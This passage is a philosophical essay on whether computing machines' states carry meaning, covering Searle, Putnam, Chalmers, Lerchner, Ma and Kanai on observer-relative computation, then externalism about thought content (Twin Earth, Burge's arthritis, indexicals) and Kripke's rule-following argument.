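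Mark Sprevak concludes that a physical process computes something only if its states represent something, because we can't tell whether the gate is an AND gate or an OR gate until we stipulate that 5 volts stands for 1. Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, replies that we can say what the gate computes without telling AND from OR. He defends Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation, on which a computer is a mechanism that processes strings of digits. A digit here is a kind of physical state, and two voltages belong to the same kind if the mechanism treats them the same way. For Dewhurst, the gate's computation consists entirely of combining two kinds of digit in a fixed way, and "AND" and "OR" are descriptions we add.

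This view has some odd consequences. Sprevak imagines two machines that are the same inside, although one plays chess and the other predicts the stock market. Dewhurst accepts that they perform the same computation. He also accepts that two machines that always give the same answers to the same sums may perform different computations if their inner organisation differs. He thinks these consequences are acceptable because the account makes what a machine computes an objective matter.

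In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Schweizer agrees that computation needs no content. One of his examples is a machine that checks whether strings of letters are grammatical in a formal language. The strings don't stand for anything, but the machine is a standard example of a computer.

### Searle's two arguments

Searle has argued that the symbols a computer processes mean nothing to it. He has also made the separate claim, on different grounds, that they are not really symbols until someone treats them as symbols.

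The Chinese room is an argument for the first claim. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with two batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching shapes in one with shapes in the other. A third batch arrives with rules for which shapes to send back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and what he sends back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is running the program by following the rules, so if running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.

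A common reply is that the man is one part of a system and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Searle's answer assumes that nothing inside a person could understand Chinese unless the person did, which defenders of the reply deny.

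The robot reply is more important for a theory of meaning. The reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal connections with the things they are supposed to be about. Searle responds that anyone who gives this reply concedes that cognition isn't only a matter of manipulating symbols, since the reply adds causal relations with the world. He also argues that the thought experiment still works, because he could be inside the robot, matching Chinese symbols by their shapes, without knowing that the symbols he receives come from the camera or that the ones he sends out move the legs.

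The first point is correct, and it counts against anyone who holds that a program is sufficient by itself. The second shows only that the man doesn't know what the symbols are connected with. According to the robot reply, the robot's states are about things in front of the camera because of that connection, which exists whether or not the man knows of it. Searle needs a further argument that a state can't be about something unless whatever processes the state knows what it is about. That requirement would be hard to meet, since no single neuron knows what a thought is about either.

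In his Chinese room argument, Searle had assumed that computers at least operate on symbols, and so have a syntax. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he went further and denied that this is a fact about their physics. A computer contains voltages, which engineers treat as 0s and 1s. They could have used water pipes instead or, as one cognitive scientist suggested, trained pigeons. Searle thinks a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made of, whereas something is a computer only because someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states.

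Searle compares computers to chairs. An explorer might find a rock shaped like a chair, but the rock doesn't function as a chair until somebody uses it as one. Similarly, Searle allows that a scientist might find a pattern in the brain that matches that of a running text editor, but he says the brain would not be running the editor unless someone interpreted it that way. He thinks the visual system doesn't compute an object's shape from its shading, just as a nail doesn't compute how far to go into the wood.

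Part of this dispute is about the word "compute". Searle and Dewhurst agree that physical systems have patterns that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. Dewhurst thinks a system computes if it has the right kind of pattern, while Searle thinks it also needs a user.

If Searle is right that syntax depends on an observer, that casts doubt on the fourth step of the argument against machines, which is that a machine's states are just symbols. Apart from its users, a computer would have only physical states and no symbols. The same goes for the brain, and Searle is sure that brains have thoughts. So something can have thoughts without being a computer in its own right, and the dependence of syntax on an observer doesn't settle whether a computer's physical states mean anything.

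### Does a stone run every program?

Searle also mentions a more extreme conclusion, that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern among its moving molecules matches the program's structure. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall is running every other program too.

Hilary Putnam gave a detailed argument of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that any ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table giving the next state. An open system is one exposed to outside influences, such as light and gravity. Putnam held that because those influences keep changing, the system is never in exactly the same total state twice.

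Suppose a stone passes through the total states *s*1, *s*2, *s*3 and *s*4 in four successive minutes. If "on" means that the stone is in *s*1 or *s*3, and "off" that it is in *s*2 or *s*4, then the stone goes on, off, on, off, just like an automaton that alternates between the two. If "red" means *s*1 or *s*4, "green" *s*2 and "amber" *s*3, then during the same four minutes the stone goes red, green, amber, red, like the automaton for a traffic light. The method works for any automaton and any length of time.

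Putnam had done more than anyone to establish functionalism, the view that mental states are a matter of how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. As Bishop and Nasuto recount in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), he later argued that having a given organisation is no more than behaving as if one had it, so functionalism "would imply behaviourism". Bishop has since used the argument against the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness, saying that rocks and clouds would then be conscious.

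In 1996 David Chalmers replied that Putnam's construction matches only what the stone happened to do. An automaton's table gives the next state for every state and, if the automaton takes inputs, for every input, including states and inputs that never occurred. Chalmers argued that a system implements an automaton only if it would have followed the table in those cases too. A real traffic light with a pedestrian button would have changed its sequence if someone had pressed the button. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the stone would have gone into some other total state, to which the mapping assigns no state of the automaton.

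He found that this requirement was not quite enough, because a system with a clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it can satisfy it for any automaton that takes no inputs. So he also required that the parts of a computational state correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and that these physical parts affect one another as the program specifies. The stone has no such parts, and a wall would have the ones WordStar needs only by an extraordinary coincidence.

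Chalmers's test distinguishes a logic gate from a wire fixed at 5 volts, even if both of the gate's inputs stay high all day and its output has the same record as the wire. The gate's output would have dropped if either input had, and the wire's would not. But the test can't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, because the gate would have given the correct result for every pair of inputs on either reading. Searle expected something like this. He thought a stricter definition, with causal relations among a program's states, could probably rule out the claim that walls run WordStar, but he said the deeper problem would remain because someone still has to assign the 0s and 1s.

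### The mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, revives this deeper problem in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that computation is a way of describing a physical process, not a physical process itself, and that the description needs a "mapmaker", an agent with experiences who divides continuous physical changes into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that computation can't produce consciousness because, in his view, there is no computation without a conscious mapmaker. His premise about computation can be examined separately from his conclusion about consciousness.

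Lerchner's main illustration is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Decoded with one key, the sequence is a melody; with another, the same melody backwards; and with a third, a stream of stock prices. He says that nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings.

That is true, but the example makes the point look stronger than it is. A single sequence, like a short string of bits, has many readings, and it leaves out what the device would have done with other inputs. The readings also differ mainly in what the voltages stand for outside the device. On the mechanistic account, a melody player and a price display that are the same inside perform the same computation, as Sprevak's two machines do.

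Lerchner also argues directly against the mechanistic account. He accepts that a transistor can settle into a stable voltage without anyone's help, which he calls discretisation. He distinguishes this from alphabetisation, which is treating a whole range of voltages as one symbol. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation, and he infers that the mapmaker's rules make the two voltages count as the same symbol.

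Another explanation is that the difference doesn't affect how the circuit behaves. If the next transistor switches the same way at 2.0 volts as at 2.1, the two voltages have the same effect, and nobody has to decide to treat them alike. An engineer chose the components to make this happen, but a lockmaker can also design a lock to open with slightly worn copies of its key, and once the lock exists, whether a given key opens it isn't a matter of interpretation.

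Bishop and Nasuto side with Lerchner. They argue that mechanistic accounts only restrict the set of systems that share a computation, and that a mapmaker still has to say which systems belong to it. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver propose that the parts of a computational model should correspond to parts of the mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto reply that a model that obeys this rule is a better map, but still a map. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski argues that evolution gave some mechanisms their functions without any interpreter. Bishop and Nasuto answer that natural selection favours useful mechanisms but doesn't also select a computational description of them. They cite the gate that computes either AND or OR as evidence that several incompatible descriptions will always be available.

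The reply about mapmakers rests on a confusion between a description and what it describes. Whales suckled their young long before zoologists classified them as mammals. The reply about evolution is better, though the gate is not the best example for it. The gate shows that we can name its two kinds of digit as we like, but Bishop and Nasuto's argument also requires that we be free to decide which voltages belong to the same kind.

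The philosopher Oron Shagrir has described a kind of device that suits their purpose better. It has three voltage levels, low, middle and high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If low and middle count as 0 and high counts as 1, the device computes AND. If low counts as 0 and middle and high count as 1, it computes OR. The higher voltages stand for 1 on both readings, so the disagreement isn't about names.

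Even so, both patterns exist in the device, and a complete description at three levels includes them both. The rest of the system may also settle which pattern matters, without an interpreter. If the device's output feeds a switch that closes only at the high level, the rest of the machine responds to the AND pattern. If the switch also closes at the middle level, the rest of the machine responds to the OR pattern.

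### Separating labels from causes

Ma and Kanai's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) is the most careful answer to Lerchner so far. They agree with him that what an observer assigns to a system can't explain consciousness, but they deny that all computational organisation is assigned by an observer. They propose two criteria for identifying computational organisation that doesn't depend on an observer's assignment.

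Their first criterion is that a property of a computing system must stay the same when someone renames the system's variables without changing how they behave, just as a triangle keeps its angles when someone swaps the names of the axes on a graph. Computing AND does not meet this criterion, but having one combination of inputs that leads to a different output from the other three does.

The other criterion requires that the property lie in how the system's variables constrain one another, and that it show up when someone intervenes on them. Ma and Kanai compare a small network that settles into stored patterns with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. If someone nudges a node in the network, the other nodes pull it back or the whole network moves to a different stored pattern. Changing an entry in the table has no such effect, because the entries don't influence one another. A recording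 of the network also fails this criterion, because it would keep playing regardless of any intervention.

They then divide the work of identifying a computation into three tiers:

| Tier | What someone chooses | An example for the gate | Can an experiment show that the choice is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Names or meanings for states | High stands for 1 | No |
| Partition | The system's boundary, its variables and the possible interventions | Count two inputs and one output, and measure voltage | Yes, if the predicted effects don't appear |
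| Grain | A measure for finding the best level of detail | Treat all voltages that have the same effects as one state | Yes, once the partition and the measure are fixed |

According to Ma and Kanai, Lerchner's melody example concerns only labels. If one engineer calls the high voltage 1 and another calls it 0, they predict the same outcome for every experiment. If they disagree about the boundary between high and low, they will predict different outcomes for some voltage, and at least one will be wrong. Lerchner could respond that choosing which interventions to consider is also a way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that this choice, unlike a label, can lead to false predictions.

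Their case has limits, which they largely acknowledge. Nothing in the system itself selects the partition, so the facts about grain are independent of the observer only once someone has chosen a suitable partition. Different measures of the best grain can also disagree about the same system. In Shagrir's device, both ways of grouping the voltages give correct predictions, so experiments can't always narrow the candidates to one. But a choice between two accurate descriptions is much less of a threat than the claim that a wall runs every program. The observer's interests may determine which description to use, but they don't affect whether it is accurate.

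A machine's physical states settle a good deal about what it computes: which differences between states matter to its operation, how each state depends on others, and what would have happened with other inputs. They don't settle which state counts as 1, and they don't always single out one correct description of the computation. The machine's internal states also don't settle whether its outputs are about chess or stock prices.

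It doesn't follow that an interpreter settles what a machine's states represent. What the state of Dennett's vending machine represents depends on which country the machine is in. Dewhurst concludes from this that an interpreter settles it, but a country is not an observer. Similarly, if Lerchner's voltages came from a microphone in a concert hall, they would have a connection with music that they don't have with the stock market, whatever key anyone used to decode them. Lerchner grants that cameras and other sensors can settle what a robot's symbols refer to, and denies only that they could give the robot experience. He therefore concedes more to the robot reply about reference than Searle did.

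### Would the same argument apply to a neuron?

Suppose a neuron fires only when two others fire together. It has the same table as the gate, with firing in place of high voltage and silence in place of low. If firing stands for 1, the neuron computes AND, and if silence stands for 1, it computes OR. Nobody designed the neuron or labeled its states, but that doesn't make either reading the correct one.

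Lerchner accepts this, saying that treating a neural spike as a symbol requires a mapmaker just as much as treating a voltage as one does. Ma and Kanai point out that neurons also discretise, since a spike either happens or doesn't, and synapses release chemicals in discrete packets. They admit that this parallel doesn't address Lerchner's separate point about assigning symbols, where he treats neurons and transistors alike.

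Lerchner and Searle therefore have to find the source of a brain's meaning outside its computations. Searle finds it in the causal powers of brains, and Lerchner finds it in experience. Bishop and Nasuto look to metabolism, because a living thing maintains itself and can die, so things matter to it. Nasuto and colleagues controlled a robot with a culture of living rat neurons, and it showed no sign of understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue is not enough without the organisation of a whole organism. The robot's failure is weak evidence for metabolism in particular, because a culture of neurons also lacks most of the structure of a rat's brain, and nearly any theory would predict that it understands nothing.

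Schweizer instead applies the argument to brains without exception. A frog has a mechanism that tracks flies, and the human brain has one that works out the position of the eyes from their velocity. He accepts that such mechanisms are finely calibrated to the world, but says their physical properties explain everything they do. On his view, calling a state of the frog's brain "about" a fly is a convenient way of talking, and there is no fact about whether it is right.

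His premise may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Who a man's grandmother was makes no difference to how his heart beats, but it is still a fact rather than a matter of convenience. Content could likewise depend on a state's history or surroundings and be real, even if it adds nothing to the forces that move the frog's tongue. On functional theories of content, it does depend on history. Schweizer thinks these theories might work for the frog, in a loose sense, but not for a belief such as that there is no greatest prime number, because there is no object for the brain to have interacted with.

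If the gate's two readings show that its states mean nothing, the same is true of the neuron's states. One could reply that the neuron takes part in meaningful thought because of something else, such as its history, its place in a living body or the experience it helps to produce. But then the case against the machine depends on showing that the machine lacks that other thing, and our freedom to relabel its voltages is no evidence of that.

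## Does what a thought is about depend on the thinker's surroundings?

Hilary Putnam opened his 1981 chapter "Brains in a Vat" with an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and by chance leaves a trail that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him, so Putnam thinks that the trail doesn't depict him, however good the likeness. He also thinks that the trail wouldn't refer to Churchill if it happened to spell his name.

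The obvious explanation is that the ant, unlike a person who draws the same line, had no thought of Churchill to give the drawing its meaning. This doesn't explain how a thought comes to be about Churchill. Thinking of him may consist in having mental images or inner words, but Putnam considers it "magical" to suppose that these refer to him by their own nature when lines in the sand do not. He compares this to the old belief that a thing's true name is necessarily connected to it.

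Two more of Putnam's examples concern the mind directly. On a planet without trees, people find a sheet of paper on which spilled paint has formed a perfect likeness of a tree. One of them later pictures it. Her mental image may be exactly like yours when you imagine a tree, but Putnam denies that it is an image of a tree. In the other example, a hypnotised man who knows no Japanese has Japanese sentences running through his head and feels that he understands them, but he still isn't thinking what they mean.

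These examples count against the idea that images, inner words and a feeling of understanding are enough for reference. They leave open whether something else internal could be enough, and some philosophers, including Brian Loar, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, trace a kind of content to conscious experience itself. Putnam holds that a word can refer to something only if the two have the right kind of causal connection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls this a causal constraint. Someone born after Churchill's death has such a connection to him through photographs, books and other people's talk.

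### The brain in a vat

Suppose that every thinking creature is, and always has been, a brain in a vat of nutrients. A computer sends signals to the brains' nerve endings, which give them all the illusion of living in an ordinary world. Nobody built the computer, which came into being by chance. Could this be our own situation? Putnam argues that it could not:

1. A term refers to a thing only if it has an appropriate causal connection with it.
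2. The brains' word "vat" has no such connection with real vats. They use the word in response to signals that produce the illusion of a vat.
3. So their word refers at most to vats in the illusion, or to the features of the program that produce them.
4. So a brain that thinks "I am a brain in a vat" is thinking that it is a brain in a vat within the illusion. That is false, because within the illusion it has a body and walks around.
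5. If we are not brains in vats, the same thought is false when we think it.
6. So the thought is false in either case, and we are not brains in vats.

Each brain is causally connected to the vat that keeps it alive. But Putnam replies that this connection has nothing special to do with the word "vat", since the brain's use of every other word depends on the vat just as much.

The last step is the weakest. Steps 4 and 5 show that the sentence "we are brains in vats" is false in either situation. To conclude that we are not brains in vats, we also have to know that our word "vat" refers to vats and not to features of a program, and a sceptic will say we don't know that. *Brains in a Vat*, a critical article that shares its title with Putnam's chapter, argues that his account and his other assumptions together imply that we can't know what we mean or think. Putnam's argument applies only to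 brains that have always been in vats. If surgeons moved someone's brain into a vat last night, her word "vat" still refers to vats.

Putnam's first premise matters more here than whether he has an answer to scepticism. The vat story assumes this premise without proving it, and anyone who thinks a brain in a vat could have thoughts about real trees will reject it.

### Water and arthritis

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, from *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), gives separate support to the view that reference depends on surroundings. It is set in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry of what they called "water". Oscar lives on Earth. His double on Twin Earth has the same appearance, feelings and inner monologue, and believes nothing about "water" that Oscar doesn't. But the lakes on Twin Earth contain a liquid that Putnam calls XYZ instead of H2O.

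Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his double's to XYZ, although their scientists would have needed about another fifty years to discover this. He concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", because the two men are the same inside and so nothing inside them can explain the difference.

Putnam rejects the view that "water" applied to both liquids in 1750 and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. He argues that when we point to a glass and say "this is water", we mean to include whatever is the same liquid as most of what people call "water". Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of research. Oscar would therefore have been mistaken to call a glass of XYZ "water" in 1750, even though nobody then could have corrected him.

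On this account, what a thought is about depends on the thinker's intentions as well as their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that if some of the "water" on Earth had been H2O and some XYZ, the word would have applied to both. The chemistry matters because Oscar uses "water" for a kind of stuff with a hidden nature. If he had used it for anything clear and drinkable, he and his double would have been talking about the same things.

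Oscar's double can't be an exact duplicate, because human bodies are mostly water. Putnam's other examples avoid this flaw. In one, he admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because other people in his community can tell the difference. On a planet where people had swapped the two words, his exact duplicate would use "elm" to refer to beeches.

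Putnam's argument was about words, and he described the two Oscars as in the same psychological state. Tyler Burge and others extended the argument to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, but his double has never come across water and has no beliefs about it. According to *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge shows that Putnam's slogan that meanings aren't in the head is misleading. The two men's thoughts differ, so meanings are in the head, but things outside the head partly determine which meanings they are. Externalism is the general view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head.

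The patient in Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) has many true beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

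Burge then imagines the same man in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various ailments outside the joints. His body has had the same history since birth. He has felt the same pains, heard the same words at the same times and said the same thing to his doctor. Only other people's use of the word is different. Burge argues that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, and that what he tells his doctor may well be true. This difference in his beliefs doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, since he could have died as soon as he had spoken.

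Burge's story involves the social environment rather than the physical one in Putnam's. It doesn't require a natural kind with a hidden nature, so it also works for sofas and contracts. It requires only someone who understands a word imperfectly and defers to people who know better. The encyclopedia article *Content, Mental* reports that Burge takes such cases to cover practically every thought that people can express in language.

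Gabriel Segal replies that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh doesn't have the concept of arthritis. The man has a wider concept of his own and wrongly uses the English word for it, so he believes the same thing in both communities. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, also thinks that Burge's argument establishes much less than its proponents claim. But the patient's reaction favours Burge, because he accepts that he was wrong about his thigh instead of telling the doctor that he meant something wider.

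Segal also points to concepts such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so it can't have contributed anything to the concept, but chemists still used the concept to reason and design experiments. Segal suspects that the concept of water explains people's reasoning in the same way, without any contribution from the environment. He may be right about reasoning, but the example can hardly show what makes other concepts refer to things, because the concept of phlogiston doesn't refer to anything.

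### "I", "here" and "now"

Even someone who rejects both of these stories has to explain thoughts that involve "I", "here" and "now". Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, gives an example that doesn't rely on imaginary chemistry or half-understood words. (This David Kaplan is a philosopher of language, not the one who writes about mechanisms.) In it, identical twins, Castor and Pollux, are raised in exactly matching conditions, and someone corrects their brains if they start to differ. Each twin sincerely says, "My brother was born before I was." Castor is right and Pollux is wrong, so they must believe different things, although they are in the same internal state.

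Kaplan separates the content of such a sentence, which is what someone says with it on a particular occasion, from its character, which is a rule that gives the content for each context. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer. "I am here now" shows why both are needed. Anyone who understands the rules knows that, recorded messages aside, nobody can say it falsely. But when Kaplan said it in Portland on 26 March 1977, the content was that he was in Portland that day, which could have been false because he might have stayed at home.

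A thinker can use such a rule without knowing which object it picks out. Kaplan describes a kidnapped heiress locked in the boot of a car, who doesn't know where she is or what time it is. She can still think "It is quiet here now", and her thought is about the place she is in and the time when she thinks it.

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess." The belief that John Perry was making a mess would not explain why he stopped, unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

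Perry concludes that we should distinguish the state a believer is in from what the believer believes by being in it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state and will check their own trolleys, but each has a belief about a different person. Rip Van Winkle, the character who sleeps for twenty years, wakes in the same state he fell asleep in, but he now has many new false beliefs, such as that he is a young man, because the world has changed around him. Some philosophers have since denied that words like "I" play any special role, but Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that they do.

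### Can a rule be the content of a thought?

Perhaps the twins share a kind of content, called narrow content, that any exact duplicate of a thinker must share, whatever the duplicate's surroundings. Stephen White and Jerry Fodor proposed that narrow content is a rule that determines what a thought is about in each environment. Oscar and his double share a rule under which their thought is about H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

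The surroundings in question have to include the past. If someone swapped the two men overnight, Oscar would still think about H2O, and he would mistake the liquid in his new kitchen for it. If he stayed for years, his "water" thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ, and he would never notice the change. (Donald Davidson's Swampman, a duplicate with no past at all, is a harder case.)

Supporters of two-part views accept that ordinary content depends on surroundings but hold that many thoughts have narrow content as well. One reason is that both Oscars go to the tap when they are thirsty, and it would be odd if psychologists needed a different explanation for each. Another comes from Saul Kripke's story of Pierre, who grows up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London, learns English and decides that "London" is not pretty, without realising that it is the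 same city. His beliefs contradict each other, but he isn't irrational. A two-part view can say that he thinks of one city in two ways, with different narrow contents.

Burge doubts that explanations of behaviour need narrow content. He argues that we often classify causes by their relation to a normal environment. For example, we distinguish a heart from an organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other.

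It is also unclear whether a rule is really content. Suppose that Oscar and his double both think "Lake Superior is full of water", and that the lake is full of XYZ. Oscar's thought is false and his double's is true, so the rule they share doesn't by itself determine when the thought is true or which liquid it is about. In this respect the rule is like the dictionary entry for "I", which doesn't refer to anybody. But convention gives "I" its rule, whereas the rule for Oscar's thought is supposed to come from his own make-up.

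One way to get closer to ordinary content is to ask whether the thought would be true in each situation in which Oscar might have it. Suppose he looks at a beaker and thinks "That beaker contains water":

| Liquid in the lakes where he grew up | Liquid in the beaker | What his thought says is in the beaker | Is the thought true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | H2O | H2O | Yes |
| XYZ | XYZ | XYZ | Yes |
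| H2O | Sulphuric acid | H2O | No |

Together with the first two columns, Oscar's internal state determines the last column, but it doesn't determine the third. Philosophers call the pattern of answers in the last column a diagonal proposition. David Chalmers reaches a similar result by asking what Oscar should conclude if he learned that the world was a certain way. For example, if he learned that XYZ had always filled the lakes, he should conclude that water is XYZ.

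So Oscar's thought and his double's share a condition for being true, roughly that the beaker contains the liquid that fills the lakes around here. This is more than a bare rule, and it can explain why the two men reason alike. But because the condition includes "around here", which liquid meets it still depends on where Oscar is. Such a condition could be intrinsic to a thought even though the thought's reference to H2O is not.

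Something still has to fix the condition. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker ask what has to stay the same when we imagine Oscar's thought in other situations. If only the physical vehicle in his brain has to stay the same, it could mean in some other situation that dogs have fur, just as the bytes for "Cat!" could stand for a number. If we also require the vehicle to mean that H2O is in the beaker, we exclude his double. If we instead require it to keep its narrow content, we assume what we set out to find. Chalmers tries to avoid the problem by relying on how Oscar would reason about each situation.

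Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne raise a further difficulty for narrow content by imagining a man whose brain has two halves that mirror each other exactly. Each half thinks "Kit is human", but one thought is about a person on his left and the other is about a wax figure on his right. The man has both thoughts at the same time, and they are internally alike, but only one is true. A rule based only on who is thinking, when, and in what world will therefore get one of them wrong. Some defenders of narrow content answer that the halves are two thinkers. Others assign content to a person's whole view of the world instead of to individual thoughts.

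### Thoughts that depend less on surroundings

Thoughts about numbers are harder to turn into Twin Earth stories. Oscar and his double both think that seven is prime, and Twin Earth has no other seven for the double to think about. But numbers are also a problem for Putnam. The number seven doesn't cause anything, so nobody could refer to it if every term needed a causal connection with its object. Either the causal constraint has exceptions, or thoughts about numbers aren't about objects in the way that thoughts about lakes are.

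Burge's argument seems to apply to thoughts about numbers too. Some mathematicians used to count 1 as a prime number. A pupil today who only half understands the word "prime" and believes that 1 is prime is wrong, but an exact duplicate of that pupil in one of those mathematicians' classrooms might have been right.

Logical thoughts are hard to explain by the thinker's surroundings for a different reason. Perhaps a mental symbol means "and" because of how the thinker reasons with it, going from two beliefs to their combination and from the combination back to each. Moving the thinker to another planet wouldn't change this pattern. But the pattern is still a kind of context, because it consists of relations to the thinker's other thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that describing the inferences people make doesn't establish which inferences are correct. The same explanation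 wouldn't work for "water", since the two Oscars reason in the same way about different liquids.

In Burge's thought experiment, the patient has the same pains in both communities. When he thinks "this hurts", he is thinking about part of his own condition, so his surroundings can make little difference to what the thought is about. An exact duplicate would feel the same kind of pain but would be thinking about his own, so what "this" refers to depends on who is thinking, much as with "I". Some philosophers also deny that what an experience is like depends only on what is inside the person.

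Pure descriptions are the remaining candidates for thoughts whose content doesn't depend on the thinker's surroundings. If Earth and Twin Earth are in the same universe, both Oscars think of the same thing when they think of the largest thing there is. In another universe something else would be largest, but the thought would set the same condition. To be independent of surroundings, the description must avoid most names, words for natural kinds, words like "here", and any word whose meaning the thinker leaves to experts. Critics doubt that enough words would be left. Such a description may also fail to single out anything familiar. If Oscar described his village pond in purely general terms, the description would fit his double's pond too, so he would have to add "the one near here" to pick out his own.

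These are real exceptions, at least to the Twin Earth argument. But they don't include thoughts about Paris, Napoleon or cats, which made the contrast between thoughts and symbols appealing. If externalists are right, what those thoughts are about depends on context.

### Dependence without an interpreter

Oscar's thought still differs from a string of bits. A programmer can read the bytes for "Cat!" as a number just by choosing a different convention, but choosing to read Oscar's thought as being about XYZ wouldn't make it so. What his thought is about depends on his own relation to the stuff in the lakes, even though nobody on either planet in 1750 knew enough to describe the difference between the two liquids. *Interview With Tyler Burge* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014) likewise defines Burge's position in terms of a creature's own relations to its physical, and sometimes its social, environment.

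A convention about the public word "arthritis" affects what Burge's patient is thinking, because he uses the word and accepts correction from people who know more about it. This may make his case seem closer to that of the bytes, but what he is thinking doesn't depend on how anyone interprets him. If a neighbour decided to treat all his thoughts about arthritis as thoughts about chess, he would still be worried about arthritis.

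## Is all meaning contextual, including the meaning of thoughts?

Twin Earth stories are hard to tell about numbers, but a more general argument, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, applies to thoughts of every kind. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a picture of an old man leaning on a stick as he walks up a steep path. The picture would look the same if the man were sliding downhill in that position, and Wittgenstein suggests that a Martian might describe it that way.

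We could add an arrow that points uphill, but a Martian might follow arrows from head to tail. A note explaining arrows would help only a Martian who already knew how to interpret the note.

Wittgenstein thinks it makes no difference if the picture is in someone's mind. Suppose the word "cube" brings an image of a cube to mind. The image alone doesn't settle whether the word applies to cubes or to triangular prisms, because some methods of projecting one shape onto another make the image fit a prism. The thinker could also imagine a diagram of the right method, but people could apply that diagram in different ways too.

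In general form, the argument has four steps:

1. Anything that could carry a meaning, including an image or an inner word, fits more than one meaning.
2. Adding another item to settle the meaning doesn't help, because the new item also fits more than one.
3. So no item has its meaning just by being the item it is.
4. So its meaning comes from its use, from the practice it belongs to or from its setting.

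Understanding is another example. Someone writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and a person watching says "Now I can go on!" The formula *n*² + *n* − 1 may have occurred to him, or he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may only have felt that the series is easy. *Philosophical Investigations* denies that any of these is the understanding itself, since the formula could occur to someone who didn't understand it. The circumstances in which the formula occurs to him justify him in saying that he understands.

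Wittgenstein treats intentions in the same way. He says that the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the everyday practice of playing it connect someone's intention to play chess with all the rules of chess.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke developed the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that he is presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, not endorsing it.

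Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic tells you that you should say 5 if you want to use "plus" as you always have. She suggests that you have always meant *quus* by "plus". *x* quus *y* is the sum of *x* and *y* when both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. So 55 quus 55 is 110, but 68 quus 57 is 5.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. She doesn't question your memory or your arithmetic, and she lets you consult every fact about your past behaviour and your mind. As Boghossian (1989) stresses in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, the challenge is therefore about whether such a fact exists, not whether you could know it. If someone who knew all the facts couldn't find one that made "plus" mean addition, there wasn't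 one, and the same would then go for what you mean today.

Your past sums don't settle which function you meant, since they all fit both. You might reply that you learned a general method of adding two heaps of marbles by pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic then suggests that by "count" you meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. A mental picture of two heaps coming together fits both methods too, and Kripke argues that you couldn't work out the answer to a new question from a special feeling of meaning addition.

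A more promising answer is that you meant addition because you were disposed to say 125 if asked. Boghossian points out that the leading theories of content are of this type. They include theories on which a mental symbol means horses because the thinker is disposed to apply it to horses, and theories on which a symbol's meaning is its role in reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke's sceptic raises three problems for these theories.

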